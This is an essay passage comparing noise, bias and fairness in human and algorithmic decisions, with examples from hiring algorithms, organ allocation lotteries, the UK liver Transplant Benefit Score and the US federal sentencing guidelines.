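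The uneven court has the lower error under the error equation. Its sentences are off by zero and two years, so its bias is 1, its noise is 1 and its mean squared error is 2. The harsh court has a bias of 2 and no noise, so its mean squared error is 4. But inequality counts in the equation only because it moves sentences away from the right ones. Anyone who thinks unequal treatment is unjust in itself will want to count it separately.

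### Comparative and non-comparative justice

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished non-comparative from comparative justice in a 1974 article, *Noncomparative Justice*. Non-comparative justice applies when what a person is due depends only on facts about that person. Convicting an innocent woman is no less unjust if the court convicts every other innocent defendant too. Comparative justice concerns how people fare in relation to one another. If a father gives one daughter twice as much cake as her sister for no reason, he wrongs the sister, even though he didn't owe her a slice of any particular size.

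The uneven court wrongs one man by the non-comparative standard, while the harsh court wrongs two. Only the uneven court does wrong by the comparative standard, because it punishes one man more than another for the same act.

If the uneven court copied the harsh one, one man would serve two more years and the other would gain nothing. Philosophers call this levelling down, and some take it as evidence that equality has no value in itself. Another view is that equality has some value, but less than two years of a man's life. On either view, the harsh court is not fairer overall.

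Ernest van den Haag, an American defender of the death penalty, argued that a murderer who deserves to die has no complaint if other murderers escape execution. His argument is more plausible when the others escape through luck than through prejudice. If juries spare white murderers and condemn black ones, they treat black defendants as worth less, which is unjust whatever each defendant deserves.

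Comparative justice matters more when there is no single deserved sentence, as with the two brothers who got three and five years for the same robbery. When a good is scarce, such as a donor kidney, fairness is almost entirely comparative, because what one patient can fairly claim depends on who else needs it.

### One arbitrary rule used everywhere

In 2022 the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argued that an arbitrary decision doesn't, by itself, wrong anyone. One of their examples is a hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. Her policy is arbitrary because it serves her own aims badly. Creel and Hellman think it would be odd if employers or lenders owed applicants a duty to pursue their own interests efficiently. They make an exception for employers who break a promise about how they will choose, and they condemn racial discrimination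 for reasons other than arbitrariness.

They think the situation changes when every employer buys the same software. If the software looks for purple shoelaces, someone with black ones can't get an interview anywhere. Shutting a person out of so many important opportunities requires a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even a rule that predicts well may lack a good enough justification if it only helps firms make money.

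Creel and Hellman limit the first half of this argument to fields where nothing prescribes the criteria for a decision, so it doesn't apply to courts. The law sets the criteria a judge should consider, and a defendant has a right to a decision on those grounds. A parole board that used irrelevant criteria would therefore wrong even the first prisoner it refused. The second half does apply, at least to decisions that people face repeatedly, such as those on parole.

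When firms all use the same ranking, the share of applicants whom every firm rejects can rise. Suppose the same people apply to ten firms, and each firm interviews a quarter of them. If the firms choose independently and at random, the share whom all n firms reject is (1 − 0.25)ⁿ, the formula given in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). For ten firms, that is about 5.6%. If all ten use the same ranking, the share is 75%.

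| | Ten independent firms | Ten copies of one rule |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews in total | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Applicants with no interview | 56 | 750 |
| Applicants with ten interviews | almost none | 250 |

The gap would be smaller in practice, because firms that judged separately would still agree about some unsuitable applicants.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in the records of pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on online games for 156 employers. Most employers had their own scoring model, but pymetrics built them all. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for every one. The average rejection rate was 41.8%. If the ten decisions had been independent at that rate, only about one applicant in 6,000 would have got ten negative recommendations.

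The shared supplier may not be responsible for all of the difference. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections followed the pattern expected from independent decisions. But those researchers had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on which were weak. Real applicants differ in ability, so ten separate recruiters might have rejected some of the same people.

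The records also show how consistency can preserve a chance error. For 330 days, pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for each new application. Someone who played badly one day because they were tired would have that result count in every application for most of a year. Testing them separately for each of ten applications would have produced more varied scores, but one bad day would have mattered less.

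In the study, 495 models scored 939 applicants, and even the least successful applicant got a positive recommendation from 52 of the models. But in a simulation of wider job searches, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

### When the number of places is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that what matters is who ends up with a job, and that a shared algorithm doesn't change how many people do. Suppose the ten firms have ten jobs each. If they share one ranking, the first firm hires the top ten applicants, the second hires the next ten, and so on. A hundred people get jobs and 900 don't, and those numbers would be the same if every firm had its own ranking.

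The shared ranking affects who misses out, and critics worry that the same people will miss out every year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent work. They also show that a mixture of algorithms can keep leaving out the same person. Suppose two firms have one job each, and one ranks three candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. A and C get the jobs, and if both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B still doesn't get one.

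This reply works for organ allocation, because the number of livers is fixed, but not for asylum, bail or parole, where a strict rule can refuse everyone and a lenient one can accept everyone. Creel and Hellman's objection is therefore strongest in some of the decisions where human judgment is also noisiest.

However, most asylum seekers get one hearing before one judge, so variety among judges doesn't give them the second chance that a job applicant has. It only changes who is harmed by mistakes. Suppose a rule treats any confusion about dates as a sign of lying, and so wrongly refuses every genuine refugee whose memory was damaged by trauma. If they are 20% of genuine refugees, judges who each wrongly refuse a random 20% would make just as many mistakes. But the judges would give every genuine refugee an 80% chance of being accepted, including those with damaged memories, whom the rule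 would always refuse.

### Lotteries instead of rankings

If only one patient can have a kidney, a hospital can't treat two patients equally, but it can give both a chance. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on the work of the philosopher John Broome, who thought it unfair for a slightly stronger claim to override a weaker one completely. Broome recommended a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim.

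In their example, one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with the kidney and another has 49%. Under a ranking, the first patient always gets the kidney, so the recipient survives 51% of the time. Under a lottery weighted by these figures, the recipient would survive 0.51² + 0.49², or about 50% of the time, so the lottery would save about one fewer life for every hundred kidneys.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that such lotteries are unfair when claims are very unequal. Suppose one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with the kidney and the other has a 1% chance. On average, the lottery still loses about one life in a hundred, as before. But when the weaker claim wins, the kidney goes to someone it almost certainly won't save, and the patient it almost certainly would have saved goes without. Since no more lives are lost on average, Hooker's objection must be about what the lottery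 does to that patient.

Jain and colleagues respond by proposing a partial lottery, which would give half of the places to the people with the strongest claims and fill the rest by drawing lots among those near the cut-off. In one simulation with places for a quarter of the applicants, this reduced the expected benefit by about 2%. When there were at least three decision-makers, the share of people whom all of them rejected also fell by more than 20%. The loss of benefit is small because people near the cut-off have similar scores, and the scores are uncertain.

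Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires a lottery when one person has the better claim. They add that even if the ideal chances were 90% and 10%, a rule that gave 100% and 0% would be closer to the ideal than a coin toss.

A lottery is also different from noise. Jain and colleagues reject human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery, because a person's lapses aren't tied to the strength of anyone's claim, and prejudice can make the bad luck fall on the same groups. They also oppose lotteries in criminal justice, arguing that a court must assess each defendant separately. That argument is too simple when several sentences would be reasonable, because two offenders can then compare their treatment. But even then a court doesn't need a lottery, as a surgeon might when two patients need the same kidney, because the court can give both offenders the same sentence.

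### Whether noise can offset bias

Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025), in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, suggest that noise can sometimes protect people from a biased adviser. In their simulation, four officers wander among 1,000 residents and decide whom to detain. An officer starts with a belief, from 0 to 1, that a resident is guilty, then gets advice from an algorithm or a colleague:

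**new belief = old beliefᵝ + noise**

The officer detains the resident if the new belief is at least 0.5. Neutral advice has a β of 1, and a lower β pushes officers towards detention. The noise is zero for an algorithm and random for a colleague.

Suppose β is 0.5 and an officer's old belief is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With the algorithm's advice, the officer detains everyone whose old belief was at least 0.25, or 75% of residents. If a colleague gives equally biased advice, with noise anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, the formula implies that the officer detains about 67%. With neutral advice, the officer would detain 50%, so the noise removes a third of the excess detentions.

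This effect is real, but it gives little reason to want noisy judges. The noise is in the advice and helps only by weakening it, so it would weaken good advice too. The officers' starting beliefs are random draws, so the simulation measures how many people they detain, not how well they choose whom to detain. A police force that knew its algorithm was biased could get the same protection by telling officers to rely on it less, or it could correct the algorithm.

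A bias can be corrected only if somebody notices it. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that noticing it may be easier with a single algorithm, because the results follow directly from one ranking. When many algorithms or people decide, the results depend on how all their choices interact. The history of the UK's liver score gives more support to the idea that a single algorithm's faults are easier to find than to the idea that they are easier to repair.

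### The UK liver score

Until March 2018, British hospitals offered a donated liver to a transplant centre, which chose the patient, according to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. A national scheme now names the patient if the donor died of a brain injury, as about half of donors do. The charity British Liver Trust says the NHS considered having the scheme give livers to the sickest patients, to those who would live longest after a transplant, or to those whose lives a transplant would extend the most.

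The NHS chose the third. A formula called the Transplant Benefit Score predicts how long each patient will survive over the next five years with the liver and without it, and the score is the difference. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that the formula uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. In its first two years, the scheme did well by its own aims, with fewer deaths on the waiting list and no drop in survival after transplants.

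But the score put younger patients at a disadvantage. In a study published in 2024, researchers ran it on the records of 1,808 patients from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit, filling in missing data with invented but typical values. The table gives the median for each age group.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UK scale) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
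| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill, but the older patients scored nearly twice as high, in large part because the score counts no more than five years of survival. A thirty-year-old might live another forty years with a new liver and a sixty-five-year-old another fifteen, but the score doesn't include this difference, which is the younger patient's main advantage. A longer predicted survival without a transplant still lowers the younger patient's score. The researchers also warned that short follow-up and biased waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate.

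So the fault was partly technical and partly moral. Doctors had few long-term records to base predictions on, but someone also decided not to count survival beyond five years. The score applied that decision to every patient on the national list. Many younger patients had to become very ill before they were likely to get an offer, while some older patients could score high enough with disease too mild to qualify for the list.

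The old system was also unfair to younger patients. They had always waited longer, according to *algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*, a 2023 agediscrimination.info report on the widening age gap. But researchers studying the old system would have had to reconstruct the reasons for thousands of separate choices. With the score, they could enter a patient's details and see how age affected the result.

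Patients found the algorithm much harder to check. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) complained that the weight given to each fact was unclear, and asked for independent experts to review it. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease usually diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties.

Repairs to the score have been slow. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, updated the score's estimates in October 2022, according to its *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was already in hospital. A full review followed, and its draft recommended that age no longer enter the score unadjusted and proposed a score based on need, a tool for calculating it, and a right of appeal. The charity PSC Support welcomed these ideas in its response, *NLOS*, but pointed out that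 some changes agreed earlier had waited more than five years. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that work on implementing it would begin, nearly eight years after the score came into use.

Some younger patients could still get a liver another way. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped went to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors chose the recipient. PSC Support calls this a lifeline because doctors could use it to help patients whom the national score disadvantaged. It wants to keep this route until the new scheme has proved fair. This supports Creel and Hellman's view that a second way of deciding can protect people from the faults of the first, even if the doctors' choices are noisier.

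A simpler rule may be easier to change. In December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority for adult donors' hearts from the following week. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that the old rule had put children behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older, and that children were waiting five times as long. Doctors and families had pressed for the change, and once the organisation agreed, a single amendment could help every child on the list.

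### The US federal sentencing guidelines

The largest attempt to use rules to remove noise from moral decisions began in the US federal courts in November 1987. Congress had set up a Sentencing Commission to write guidelines, largely because judges sentenced so differently. The Commission studied about 10,000 past cases and often started from the average sentence, much as a model of a judge would, but it deliberately set harsher sentences for some crimes. Its table has 43 levels of seriousness and six categories of criminal history. An offender at level 20 with little or no record should get 33 to 41 months. Judges had to stay within the range except in limited circumstances until January 2005, when the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*.

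Researchers have compared the average sentences of judges in the same courthouse. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) found that two typical judges' average sentences differed by 17%, or 4.9 months, just before the guidelines took effect, and by 11%, or 3.9 months, from 1988 to 1993. Crystal Yang studied nearly 400,000 defendants in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014). Under the mandatory guidelines, a relatively harsh judge gave sentences about 2.8 months longer than an average judge did. This difference roughly doubled after *Booker*.

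The guidelines reduced noise, and relaxing them brought much of it back. These averages measure only level noise. The table may also have reduced pattern noise, perhaps by more than it reduced level noise.

The sentencing guidelines moved some discretion from judges to prosecutors rather than removing it, because the sentencing range depends heavily on the charge and prosecutors choose the charge. Yang found that prosecutors were an important source of the remaining differences, since they did not seek mandatory minimum sentences in every eligible case and seemed to adjust to the judge. Prosecutors can also decide privately not to bring a charge, while judges explain their sentences in open court.

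Many judges hated the system. The Commission told them that an offender's age, family ties and job were not ordinarily relevant. In 1990 J. Lawrence Irving, a federal judge in San Diego, resigned in protest. Kate Stith, one of the researchers who had measured the fall in disparity, was also a leading critic of the guidelines. She and José Cabranes, a federal judge, argued in *Fear of Judging* (1998) that the guidelines had replaced moral judgment with mechanical calculation.

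Sentences also became longer. If 4.9 months was 17% of the average sentence before the guidelines and 3.9 months was 11% of it afterwards, the average rose from about 29 months to about 35. If judges' averages follow a bell curve, these differences of 4.9 and 3.9 months correspond to level noise of about 4.3 and 3.5 months, so noise² fell from about 19 to 12. By the error equation, if the old average was right, making every sentence 2.6 months longer would add enough bias to cancel that gain. The actual increase was more than twice as large.

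That calculation is too limited to judge the guidelines by. It leaves out any reduction in pattern noise, and the mix of cases was changing. The severe drug laws Congress passed in 1986 would also have lengthened sentences anyway. Most importantly, we don't know that the old average was right, and the Commission thought it was too low for some crimes, including fraud. But a rule that makes judges' sentences more alike can easily do more harm by making them harsher than it prevents by reducing noise.

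Cocaine sentences are a clear example of a consistent rule that many people came to think unjust. Under a 1986 law, selling 5 grams of crack carried the same five-year minimum as selling 500 grams of powder cocaine, and the Commission built this 100-to-1 ratio into its table. Most people convicted of crack offences were Black. The ratio was public, and in 1995 the Commission itself proposed treating the two forms equally. Congress rejected the proposal and kept the ratio until 2010, when it reduced it to 18 to 1.

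By then, judges had begun to correct the rule themselves. In 2007 the Supreme Court confirmed that they could give crack offenders shorter sentences than the guidelines advised because they disagreed with the ratio. Some judges did this and others did not, so identical offenders could get different sentences. Sentencing became less consistent, but crack offenders whose judges rejected the ratio were better off.

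However, Black defendants as a group did not clearly benefit when judges regained discretion. In *Free at Last?* (2015), Yang found that the sentencing gap between comparable Black and white defendants grew by almost two months after *Booker*.
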